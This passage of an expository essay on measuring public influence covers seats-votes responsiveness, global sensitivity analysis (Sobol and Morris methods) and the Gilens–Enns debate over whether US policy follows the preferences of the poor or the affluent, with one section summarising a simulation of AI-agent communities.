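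The two definitions also agree for Colorado's 2011 map. In *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states*, Nagle and Ramsay (2020) found a responsiveness of 3.3 at the state's average vote and nearly the same value at other vote shares, because the curve was almost straight. A 5-point swing would move about one of the state's seven seats. They got a smooth curve from so few districts by counting probable wins as fractions of a seat.

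By contrast, the seats-votes curve for the congressional map Pennsylvania used from 2012 to 2016 was nearly flat across the vote shares recorded in the state since 2006, according to the Princeton Gerrymandering Project. *Measures of Partisan Bias for Legislating Fair Elections* (2015) estimates that Democrats would have needed 58% of the vote to win half the seats, and that reaching that share would have won them four more districts. Either definition would rate the map as unresponsive, which would be correct for any swing short of a landslide.

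A flat stretch like this can be deliberate. Katz and colleagues explain that politicians who draw the districts and fear losing votes later have a reason to seek low responsiveness, because it protects their party's seats from unfavourable swings. They can get it by keeping districts away from an even split. If interested parties can choose where the thresholds go, a study of ordinary swings may find no effect because those parties planned for such swings. Partisan line-drawing left the national map with fewer close districts. Kenny and colleagues estimate that a one-point swing in the vote shifts 7.8 seats under the actual map, compared with 9.2 under simulated neutral maps.

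Combining many thresholds also doesn't help if the outcome we care about has its own threshold. Control of the House requires 218 seats. Kenny and colleagues estimated that Democrats needed 51.1% of the vote to win half the seats on the 2022 map. After several states redrew their maps, *Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026) estimated that they needed 52.4% for a majority. By that estimate, a rise from 50% to 52% would have won them more seats but not control. Democrats won at least 257 seats in November 2026, although *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) concluded that Republicans still did better than they would have on the 2024 maps. The swing to Democrats was large enough to change control of the House despite the new maps.

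### Thresholds without a voting rule

Thresholds can also appear without voting. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated small communities of AI agents, each run by a language model that chose its actions each day. An agent started with seven to nine units of resources and used up about one a day. To get more, it worked at one of three factories, which became much more productive as more workers joined. Agents could also exchange messages, give resources away, attack each other or spend resources to create a new agent. Any agent that ran out of resources died.

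The team gave agents short written instructions to hold or reject a value, such as benevolence, tradition or power. They set the probability that an agent received the instruction at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and ran three simulations at each level, starting each one with 15 GPT-4o agents. The main outcome was the average population over the run, divided by the starting population.

Some of the changes were abrupt. Communities in which every agent valued benevolence scored nearly twice as high as those in which 75% did. When about half the agents valued power, the score fell almost to zero. But Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about where the tipping points are. In the main text, they put the tipping point at about 25% for rejecting benevolence and about 75% for valuing power, and say that the largest shifts for most values came at 50%. In the appendix, they put it at about 50% for benevolence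 and tradition, and say that scores were already near zero when 50% of agents valued power, even though the breakpoints often appeared closer to 75%.

With only five levels and three runs per level, a large difference between 75% and 100% could be a sudden jump or a steep but steady climb, and random variation between runs could shift the apparent tipping point. One agent in a group of 15 is almost 7% of the population, so the experiment couldn't have tested a 5-point change. When the team repeated it with a Mistral model, they found similar patterns on a different scale, and they warn against treating the exact thresholds as universal.

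The agents' values were also not preferences about the outcome. Instructions to ignore other people's needs, for example, did not include a preference for the community to collapse. Although there was no voting rule, Zhang and colleagues built some sharp changes into the environment, including death when resources ran out. Their results are therefore better evidence that interactions between agents can produce thresholds than evidence that any particular human society has them.

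In a further experiment, communities started with 3 to 33 agents. They tended to settle at one population level, but those that fell below a second, lower level tended to shrink towards collapse. The estimated gap between the two levels was 19.0 agents without any instructions, 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence, and 21.4 when half rejected tradition. Like the margin of victory, this gap measures the distance to a threshold, and it can shrink a great deal before the population changes much.

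Small disturbances may reveal such a threshold before a community crosses it, because systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly. To look for this slowing, the team measured how closely each day's deviation from the average population resembled the previous day's. The correlation was 0.985 without instructions and 0.993 when half the agents rejected benevolence. The difference is in the expected direction but seems too small to serve as a warning by itself. Majority rule produces no such slowing, since a proposal one vote short fails just as quickly as one that nobody supports, but in the town we can count how many votes a proposal lacked.

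## Measuring sensitivity across the whole range of preferences

We can count how many more votes the town's proposal needs because the town's written rule sets a threshold. Where nobody knows the thresholds, we can instead measure global sensitivity, which is how much the outcome varies as preferences vary over a wide set of possibilities.

The methods come from research on computer models with many uncertain inputs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a river will overflow a dyke. The aim is to find which of its eight inputs, including the river's flow and the dyke's height, matter most. To measure human influence, we can treat a society as the model. Its inputs are people's preferences and anything else that affects the outcome, such as the wishes of officials.

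### Splitting the variance of an outcome

We first treat what people want and what officials do as random, giving each input a probability distribution. The outcome is then random too, and we can ask how much of its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, comes from each input.

Let the inputs be $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and the outcome $Y$. The first-order Sobol index of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

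We calculate the numerator by holding $X_i$ at one value, averaging the outcome over all the other inputs, repeating this for every other value of $X_i$, and taking the variance of those averages. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the index as the fraction by which we would expect the outcome's variance to fall if we could fix that input.

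Two inputs can also have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, called an interaction:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i, X_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} - S_i - S_j.$$

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, show why these shares add up to 1. We can write the outcome as its overall average, plus an effect of each input, plus an extra effect of each pair, and so on up to all the inputs together. If the inputs are independent, these pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome.

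With ten inputs there are 1,023 such shares, so researchers usually compute only the first-order indices and the total indices. The total index of an input adds its own share to the shares of all the interactions that include it. If $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$, it is

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The total index of $X_i$ is the share of variance that we would expect to remain if we knew every input except $X_i$. A total index near zero means that the input hardly matters. Total indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both.

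### The town gives its mayor a veto

Suppose the town still votes by majority, but the street closes only if the mayor also signs the proposal. The mayor is equally likely to sign or veto it, whatever the vote. Support is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%.

The street closes if support is above 50% and the mayor signs, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An outcome that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise has variance $q(1-q)$, so the variance here is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

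We find opinion's share by holding support fixed and averaging over the mayor's decision. The street closes half the time if support is above 50% and never if it is below. The averages are 1/2 and 0, each with probability 1/2, so their variance is 1/16. Dividing this by the total variance, 3/16, gives opinion a first-order index of 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the mayor. The last third is their interaction, because a majority and a signature each make a difference only when the other is present. Opinion and the mayor's decision therefore each have a total index of 2/3.

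Now suppose we think support could only be between 40% and 55%. The chance of a majority is 1/3, the chance of closure is 1/6, and the outcome's variance is 5/36. With support fixed, the average outcome is 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2/36 and opinion's index is 0.4. With the mayor's decision fixed, the average outcome is 1/3 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/36 and the mayor's index is 0.2. The interaction's index is the remaining 0.4.

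If support could only be between 35% and 45%, the street would never close. The variance would be zero, so the indices would be undefined because their formulas would divide zero by zero. Anyone who chose this range would learn as little about the voters' influence as the person who imagined a 5-point rise.

| Range of support | Chance of closure | Variance of the outcome | Variance from opinion alone | Opinion's index | Mayor's index | Interaction |
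|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 40–55% | 1/6 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40–51% | 1/22 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 35–45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

### A share of influence is not an amount

As the range narrows from 0–100% to 40–51%, the index for opinion rises from 1/3 to 0.48, but the variance that comes from opinion alone falls by two thirds. The mayor's contribution falls even faster, because majorities are rare in the narrower range and a veto only matters when there is one. Comparing only the indices would suggest that the voters had gained influence, even though changes in opinion were making less difference to the street.

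The problem is worst when opinion is the only input that varies. Suppose one council changes its spending by up to 10 dollars in response to opinion, and another changes it by up to 10 million. Opinion's index is 1 in both cases, because opinion accounts for all the variance, however small. Anyone who reports a Sobol index should therefore also report the variance, or the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the outcome. The indices would also change if the mayor signed nine times in ten, or if some levels of support were more likely than others.

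Sobol indices can also change with the scale of the outcome, such as when we measure a budget in the logarithm of dollars instead of dollars. Francom and Nachtsheim describe an alternative, the delta index, that stays the same under such changes. It compares the whole distribution of outcomes before and after we fix an input, whereas a Sobol index uses only the variance. In a model of metal strength with ten inputs, the second most important input was different under the two indices. Sobol indices don't have this scale problem when the outcome is yes or no, because rescaling two values can't change each input's share of the variance.

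According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), Sobol indices require independent inputs and a single number as the outcome. Opinions on related issues are rarely independent, so they require different indices. A society also has many outcomes, and each needs its own analysis. In an application to vehicle design, *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) treated the designers' preferences as random. Each set of preferences led to a different best design, and the paper analysed the variation in each design goal separately.

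### Estimating the indices by sampling

We can do the arithmetic by hand for two inputs, but when there are more, researchers run the model many times on random inputs. A simple way to estimate an input's first-order index is to fix that input at one value, run the model thousands of times, and repeat this for many other values. The pick-freeze method, which uses pairs of runs that share some inputs, needs fewer runs in total.

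We can estimate opinion's first-order index in the town from pairs of runs that share a randomly drawn level of support but have separate random draws of the mayor's decision. In each run, we record whether the street closes. The covariance between the two outcomes, which measures how far they move together, equals the numerator of the index. The street closes in both runs with probability 1/8. If the runs were unrelated, that probability would be 1/16, so the covariance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. Dividing by the variance of the outcome, 3/16, gives 1/3, as before.

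For the total index, keep the mayor's decision and draw a new level of support. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the general procedure. It starts with two tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, each with one row per run and one column per input. For each input $i$, a new table $A_B^{(i)}$ copies $A$ but takes column $i$ from $B$. If $f$ is the model and $N$ is the number of rows, one estimate of the total index, due to Jansen, is

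$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the town, the two outcomes differ if the mayor signs and the two levels of support are on opposite sides of 50%, which has a probability of 1/4. Half of that is 1/8, and dividing by 3/16 gives 2/3. Puy and colleagues compared eight formulas of this kind under randomly varied conditions, including the type of model, the number of inputs and the number of runs. Jansen's was among the most accurate for both ranking inputs and estimating the true values.

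Researchers usually need $N(k+2)$ runs to estimate both indices for all $k$ inputs. Iooss and Lemaître report that it can take 10,000 runs to estimate one input's index with an uncertainty of 10%. It is easy to run a voting rule that many times but hard to run a simulated society that often. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran only fifteen simulations of their AI communities for each value.

One remedy is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the slow model. For the strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim built one from 1,000 runs, and its indices matched those from two million runs of the model itself. But if a system has sudden thresholds, an emulator fitted to a few runs may smooth them over, so this result may not carry over to voting.

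Small Sobol' indices are especially hard to estimate. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes a bias in the classical pick-freeze estimate that shrinks as the sample grows, and recommends a different formula for indices below about 0.1. Anyone looking for a gradual loss of human influence might need to distinguish an index of 0.05 from one of 0.02, and ordinary sampling error could hide that difference.

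Pick-freeze also requires rerunning the system with some inputs held fixed, which nobody can do with a real society. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) studies estimates that need only one ordinary sample. To make them, we sort the observations by one input and compare the outcomes of adjacent observations. With records from 500 towns, for example, we could sort the towns by voters' support and check how often adjacent towns in that order made the same decision. This would mislead us if support were related to other causes of the decision. If towns with high support also tended to have friendly mayors, we would attribute some of the mayors' influence to the voters.

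### Changing one opinion at a time

To avoid extensive sampling, many researchers start from their best guess for every input and change one input at a time. Any change in the outcome must then come from that input. This method is enough if the response curve for every input is a straight line and the inputs don't interact, but otherwise it can miss most of the system's behavior.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. If three inputs are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, their possible combinations form a cube with the best guess at its centre. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point it reaches is inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball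 fills only about 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube, and the method explores only ten lines within that ball.

The percentage measures how much remains unexamined, not how wrong the conclusions are. If interactions are weak, ten lines may be enough. But interactions are common in politics, where support for one policy often depends on another. Suppose the town council will close the street only if a majority wants it closed and a majority also wants a new bus route, and each idea currently has 40% support. Raising support for just one of them to 100% changes nothing, but raising both to 55% closes the street. If the two levels of support are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, the mathematics is the same as with the mayor's veto, so each has a total index of 2/3, even though changing one at a time from 40% would suggest that neither matters.

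Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity and uncertainty analysis and found that about a third still changed one input at a time. Fewer than one in ten of the 280 used a clearly linear model. Some researchers also dislike global methods because the results can be inconveniently uncertain. The review cites the economist Edward Leamer's concern that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable. In the town, someone who wanted to make the voters look powerless could choose the 35–45% range.

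### The Morris method

A compromise is to change one input at a time, but from many different starting points. This is the Morris method, after the statistician Max Morris. The method places each input on a grid of levels, picks a random starting combination and moves each input in turn by a fixed step $\Delta$. The elementary effect of input $j$ is the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step:

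$$E_j = \frac{f(X + \Delta e_j) - f(X)}{\Delta},$$

where $e_j$ means that only input $j$ moves. After $r$ repetitions, usually between 4 and 10, researchers compute two numbers for each input. The mean absolute effect, $\mu^*$, measures overall influence. The standard deviation of the effects, $\sigma$, shows whether the influence depends on the starting point. An input with a small $\mu^*$ hardly matters. If $\mu^*$ is large and $\sigma$ is small, the input has much the same effect everywhere. If both are large, its effect is curved or depends on other inputs, but the method can't tell which.

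The Morris method needs only $r(k+1)$ runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that Sobol indices for a model with 12 inputs need 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. On the strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim's Morris analysis took 44 runs and identified inputs 6, 3 and 7 as important. The Sobol indices were consistent with this, attributing about 70%, 10% and 5% of the variance to these inputs individually. The Morris method doesn't show how the variance divides among the inputs, so researchers often use it to discard unimportant inputs before a fuller analysis.

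The size of the step still matters. Suppose we apply the Morris method to the town with the veto, using steps of 5 points of support. A step changes the outcome only if it crosses 50% and the mayor signs, which has a chance of about 1 in 38. An analysis with ten repetitions would therefore miss the effect of opinion roughly three times out of four. If we use four levels of support (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and a step of 2/3, every step crosses 50%. Opinion then shows an effect whenever the mayor signs, and the chance of missing it in ten repetitions is 1 in 1,024.

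A related approach averages the squared slope of the response over many starting points. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) explains how this average sets an upper limit on the total Sobol index. Francom and Nachtsheim calculated these limits with only 200 runs and correctly found that two of the ten inputs contributed nothing. For the most important input the limit was 1.6, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. The limit holds only for responses without sudden jumps, so the approach fails under majority rule, where the slope is zero except at the threshold. The limit would appear to be zero there, although opinion's total index is 2/3.

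### When local and global verdicts differ

A system can have high or low sensitivity of either kind, which gives four combinations:

| | High global sensitivity | Low global sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **High local sensitivity** | A council that spends whatever share of its budget residents want on parks | A council that follows small changes in what residents want for parks but refuses large ones |
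| **Low local sensitivity** | A majority vote on closing the street when support is 40% | A king who keeps wine cheap whatever his subjects want |

Suppose residents want 20% of the budget to go to parks, and two councils each spend 20%. The first would spend any share that residents wanted. The second follows them if they want between 18% and 22%, and otherwise spends 20%. If residents come to want 21%, both councils spend 21%, so the slope is 1 for both. If the desired share is instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, the first council's spending has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, and the second's has one of about 0.23. But opinion has a Sobol index of 1 for both, because nothing else varies.

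If residents had never wanted a change of more than 2 points, records of ordinary budgets couldn't distinguish the two councils, because both would have done exactly what residents asked every year. This matters for Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment argument, because a society could keep granting modest requests long after it had lost the ability to grant a large one.

By contrast, the street vote has a slope of zero at 40% support. Over the whole range of support, though, the street closes half the time, so the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome. The slope is the right measure for predicting whether a modest campaign this year will change the result, but the global measure is better for finding out whether the voters could ever get their way.

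A global measure can also give a system credit for responding to preferences that nobody is likely to hold. If closing the street required 95% support, the outcome would have a standard deviation of 0.22 over the 0–100% range, even if the town's support never came close to 95%. MUCM's *Definition of Term*, an entry in an online guide for computer modellers, warns that global measures are arbitrary unless there is a well-defined reason for the ranges.

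Local and global tests can also give different results because they differ in how large a change they make to one input relative to another. Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, applied both to a model of protein molecules that multiply at one rate and disappear at another. The average number of molecules depends only on the difference between the two rates, so equal changes to either should matter equally. Their local test raised each rate by 20%. Because the disappearance rate started ten times as high, its increase was ten times as large and had a much greater effect. In their global test, the two rates varied over ranges of 0.95 and 1.5, which are much closer. Similarly, a 20% increase in support is 1 percentage point for an idea that 5% of people like, but 10 points for one that half of them like.

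Razavi and Gupta (2015), in *What do we mean by sensitivity analysis?*, point out that sensitivity is clearly defined only at a single point, where it is a slope. Global sensitivity has no unique definition, and different methods can reach conflicting conclusions about the same system. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2020), in their review *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, advise researchers to decide what question they want to answer before they choose a method.

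Using a global method still involves choosing how large a change to imagine. *Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models* (Haghnegahdar and Razavi, 2017) argues that every method has a built-in scale of change. Methods based on slopes, including Morris's, emphasise small changes, while Sobol's emphasises large ones. The paper recommends measuring sensitivity at many scales. In the town with the veto, if we pick a starting level of support at random and raise it by a fixed amount, a 5-point rise closes the street about 1 time in 38, a 15-point rise about 1 time in 11, and a 50-point rise 1 time in 2. Publishing the probability for every size of rise would let readers look up the size they consider relevant.

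## What studies of public opinion and policy show about ordinary shifts

Anyone looking up a size of change in such a list needs to know how far opinion usually moves. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro assembled American polls from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once in the same words. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) reports that public opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points on 58% of these questions.

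They used 6 points as the cutoff because smaller differences between polls are often due to chance. If two polls each question 1,000 randomly chosen people and opinion is evenly split, the results will differ by more than 4.4 points about one time in twenty, even if nobody has changed their mind. Real polls are usually less precise. The 58% may therefore include questions on which opinion moved by 3 or 4 points without the polls detecting it, and a shift of that size can decide a close vote.

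Page and Shapiro found 556 changes that were large enough to count. Of these, 44% were smaller than 10 points, about 43% were between 10 and 20 points, and 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points, usually building up over many years. The 5-point rise that left the town's street open would have been too small to count in their data, but the 15-point rise that closed it would probably have been larger than most of the changes they found. Someone who considers only the shifts that usually happen within a few years will often choose a range that doesn't reach the threshold.

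Opinion also seldom went back and forth. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to reveal reversals, such as two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, and only 31 showed any. For another set of 80 questions, which pollsters repeated after a few weeks or months, the level of support in the first poll accounted for 85% of the variation in the second.

Individuals may still change their minds often while the totals stay stable. Page and Shapiro think that many of these changes cancel out, so net change is smaller than gross switching. They could nearly always link movements in the totals to wars, recessions, slow social change or news coverage.

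### Whether policy moves with opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979 to see whether the two moved in the same direction. They called this match "congruence", but because it compares two changes, it is closer to responsiveness as defined above. They found considerable agreement, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. They also concluded that opinion affected policy more than the reverse, though they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

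A threshold rule could produce this pattern, because large shifts are more likely to cross a threshold. But there are at least three other explanations. Large shifts usually took many years, which gave governments more time to act and voters more elections in which to replace them. The events that moved opinion a long way may also have moved officials directly, as in Bartels's example of defence spending. And some of the smallest recorded changes were probably sampling errors, with no real shift in opinion for policy to follow.

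Checking only whether policy and opinion move in the same direction also sets a low standard. A policy that changed at random would move the same way as opinion about half the time, so 50% agreement would be no evidence of influence. A government that raised spending by 1% after the public came to want it doubled would count as a match.

Officials may also fail to notice small shifts. Newport, Shapiro and colleagues (2013) argued in *Polling and Democracy*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that leaders needed help to find polls, judge their quality and combine them into a clear summary. They proposed that the association consider a central database of polls and analysis, sorted by topic. An official who has seen only one of the polls is unlikely to notice a 6-point shift that researchers can barely distinguish from noise.

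### Comparing many policies at once

Following opinion over time requires pollsters to ask the same question at least twice. Many researchers instead compare levels of support across places or policies at roughly one time. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out the standard formula, which Christopher Achen used in 1978:

$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Preferences} + e.$$

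Here $\beta$ is the slope, which researchers treat as responsiveness, $\alpha$ is the intercept, and $e$ covers everything else that affects policy. Suppose we measure both preferences and policy on a scale from 0 to 100 and find $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Places that want 40 get 30 on average, and places that want 60 get 40. A 20-point difference in what people want goes with a 10-point difference in what they get. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, policy matches preferences everywhere, apart from $e$.

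A straight line has the same slope for changes of any size, so fitting one rules out the disagreement between the town's two measurers by assumption. If the true response curve is a step, the fitted slope depends on how many cases are on each side of the step.

The best-known study of this kind is by Martin Gilens, who later worked with Benjamin Page. Gilens collected national survey questions about 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, he fitted a curve relating support to income to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of family income, called the poor, the middle and the affluent below. He then checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

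The data include only one level of support for each proposal, so the study can't follow a proposal as it becomes more popular. It can show that popular proposals pass more often than unpopular ones. To conclude that a proposal would pass more often if it *became* popular, we have to assume that popular and unpopular proposals are otherwise alike. If cheap proposals tend to be popular and officials pass them because they are cheap, the slope would be positive even if officials never considered public opinion. The four-year limit can make the slope too low, since a proposal adopted in the fifth year counts as a failure. MIT News reports that large policy shifts in the American states accumulate from small responses over many years.

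Because a proposal either passes or fails, Gilens related the odds of adoption to the odds of support. If support rises from 50% to 80%, the odds of support go from even to 4 to 1, and with a slope of 0.5 this doubles the odds of adoption. Across all the proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

We can't tell from these two numbers whose wishes mattered, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support among middle-income people. Even if officials listened only to the affluent, poor people's opinions would still predict policy. Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which support in two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, this left 723 proposals. The slope was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02, indistinguishable from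 zero, for the poor.

We can use the published coefficients to convert these slopes into chances of adoption. When support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the predicted chance rises from 20% to 47%. The same rise among the poor increases it only from 34% to 35%. A more ordinary rise in support among the affluent, from 40% to 50%, increases the predicted chance only from 28% to 32%.

Gilens concluded that when income groups disagree, policy responds to the affluent and hardly at all to anyone else. Gilens and Page later wrote that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. More than 8,250 academic works have cited this research.

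### Simpson's paradox

Enns argues that Gilens got the near-zero slope because he kept only the proposals on which the groups disagreed. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when we combine the parts. An invented example with four proposals shows how this can happen here.

Suppose the poor and the affluent have equal influence. A proposal's chance of adoption starts at 10% and rises by 1 percentage point for every 4 percentage points of support from either group. If the affluent like a proposal more than the poor do, its chance rises by another 10 points for some other reason, such as help from lobbyists.

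| Proposal | Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The affluent | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B | The affluent | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | The poor | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| D | The poor | 60% | 40% | 35% |

The affluent like proposals A and B more than C and D. Support among the poor is 20 points higher for B than for A, and B's chance of adoption is 10 points higher. C and D differ by the same amounts, and again the proposal that the poor like more is more likely to be adopted.

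When all four are combined, a proposal that 20% of the poor support has a 35% chance of adoption. When 40% support it, the chance is either 45% or 25%, which averages 35%, and when 60% do, it is 35% again. As support among the affluent grows, by contrast, the chance rises steadily from 25% to 35% to 45%. The poor appear to have no influence because the proposals they like most are the ones without the bonus.

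A larger bonus makes the poor's influence look negative. With a 20-point bonus, the average chance falls from 45% to 35% as support among the poor rises from 20% to 60%, even though their support still raises every proposal's chance as much as before.

Keeping only the disagreements makes this worse. Support among the poor can't be above 90% for a proposal that the affluent like at least 10 points more than the poor do, or below 10% for one that the poor like at least 10 points more. The filter therefore tends to leave lower support among the poor for the first kind of proposal than for the second. Gilens's data also had more proposals of the first kind. Enns counts this imbalance as a further cause of the distortion, though the four-proposal example shows that the paradox can occur without it.

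One of Enns's three tests of this explanation used 1,000 simulated datasets modelled on Gilens's data, in which the poor and the affluent had the same influence, with a slope of 0.164 each. When Enns applied the 10-point filter and estimated the slopes as Gilens had, the typical results were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. These are almost the same as the results from the real data, and the estimate for the affluent is three times the true slope in the simulations.

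Enns then discarded some of the real proposals until both kinds had the same distribution of support. The flat line for the poor became an upward slope similar to the one for the affluent. In the third test, Enns kept all 723 proposals and added a term to the formula marking whether the affluent liked a proposal more, which corresponds to the bonus in the example. The slope became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. With this term, when support among the poor rises from 20% to 80%, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 14% to 28% for proposals the poor liked more, and from 34% to 56% for proposals the affluent liked more.

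The same filter produced odd results for other groups. Two studies that used Gilens's data to compare men and women found that women's preferences had no relationship with policy, or even a negative one. These findings disappeared when Enns corrected for the paradox. Applying the filter to political parties would suggest that American policy ignored both Democrats and independents for more than two decades.

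### Why the correction doesn't settle whose preferences matter

The four-proposal example fits a rule under which the poor have as much influence as the affluent, but it also fits one under which they have none. Suppose that the chance of adoption is 15% plus half the support among the affluent. Proposal A then gets 15 + 20 = 35%, B gets 45%, C gets 25% and D gets 35%, as in the table. Nobody could tell from these four rows whether both groups have influence and some proposals get a bonus, or whether officials listen only to the affluent.

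Enns found the same problem in simulations based on the real data. When only the affluent influenced policy, the corrected method gave a slope of 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When only the poor influenced policy, it gave 0.31 for both. Even on the proposals where the groups disagreed by more than 10 points, their support had a correlation of 0.60, which was enough to make a group with no influence appear to have some.

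Other methods don't solve this. Some researchers use the gap between the groups to predict policy. If $R$ is support among the affluent and $P$ is support among the poor, their formula is

$$\text{Policy} = a + c(R - P).$$

This formula forces a one-point rise in $P$ to have exactly the opposite effect to a one-point rise in $R$, whatever the data contain. Adding a separate term $bP$ gives $a + (b-c)P + cR$, which is equivalent to giving each group's support its own coefficient. Gilens and Page included all three income groups and corrected for errors in the polls. Enns shows that the result depends heavily on how much of the error the groups are assumed to share, and the true amount is unknown.

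Enns therefore recommends using these data only to study the public as a whole. Gilens had also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups on the 1,779 proposals. Enns used these positions and overall public support to predict which proposals passed, scaling every predictor from 0 to 1. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with mass membership, such as unions. With interest groups' positions held fixed, the odds of adoption were therefore about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular one. The difference between the coefficients for the public and business groups was not statistically significant.

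This is good evidence that the average citizen's opinion predicts policy, but it can't show that opinion causes policy. Overall public support has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so it would predict policy well even if officials listened only to the affluent. Enns's result for the public has the same problem as the results for separate income groups. The factor of 22 also compares proposals at the extremes of popularity, and American opinion usually shifts by much less than the gap between those extremes.

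### What remains of the original conclusion

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much the political conclusion changes. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."?* (2026), he accepts the statistical argument but points out that proposals still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. That sounds close to what most people took from Gilens's work.

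Enns replied that this is a difference in the intercept, while Gilens's claim was about the slope. A higher intercept means that some kinds of proposal do better at every level of support, not that officials ignore what the poor want. Enns also doubts that the higher intercept benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The higher support among the affluent raised the proposal's predicted chance of adoption, although about 83% of them didn't support it.

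The Medicare example shows that the affluent don't always gain, but it doesn't explain the difference. By Enns's own estimates, a proposal supported by half of the affluent had a 38% chance of passing when support among the poor was at least 10 points lower, and a 24% chance when it was at least 10 points higher. If both groups had equal influence and nothing else mattered, the pattern would be reversed. Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals favoured by the poor face a harder political environment, including opposition from interest groups or from politicians themselves. That would disadvantage the poor even if officials responded equally to a change in either group's opinion.

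Enns and Gelman agree that the data contain almost nothing about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned a little over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. Gelman's view that rich people have outsized power did not come from these studies, so a flaw in them doesn't refute it.

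Gelman also suggests that elected officials could resemble their richer voters without trying to please them. In earlier work on American states, he and his colleagues found that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states followed the views of upper-income voters much more closely than those of lower-income voters. Terry Bouricius, a political theorist who commented on the journal's page for Enns's article, notes that nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10% by income and may simply share the preferences of their class. In that case, they might not change their positions if the affluent changed their minds.

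Enns and Gilens were already arguing before the 2026 article. In 2015, Gilens answered an earlier critique by Enns with *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, which objects to counting coincidental agreement as representation. This objection is about influence, and it still stands after Enns's correction. Enns has shown that Gilens's data can't establish that poor and middle-income Americans are powerless, but the data also can't establish that they have influence of their own.

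### Referendums and proposals nobody has made

One reader of Gelman's post recommended referendums over polls as evidence, because people vote on an actual law instead of answering a pollster's summary of it. Matsusaka used referendum votes to compare responsiveness and congruence, and found the two almost unrelated.

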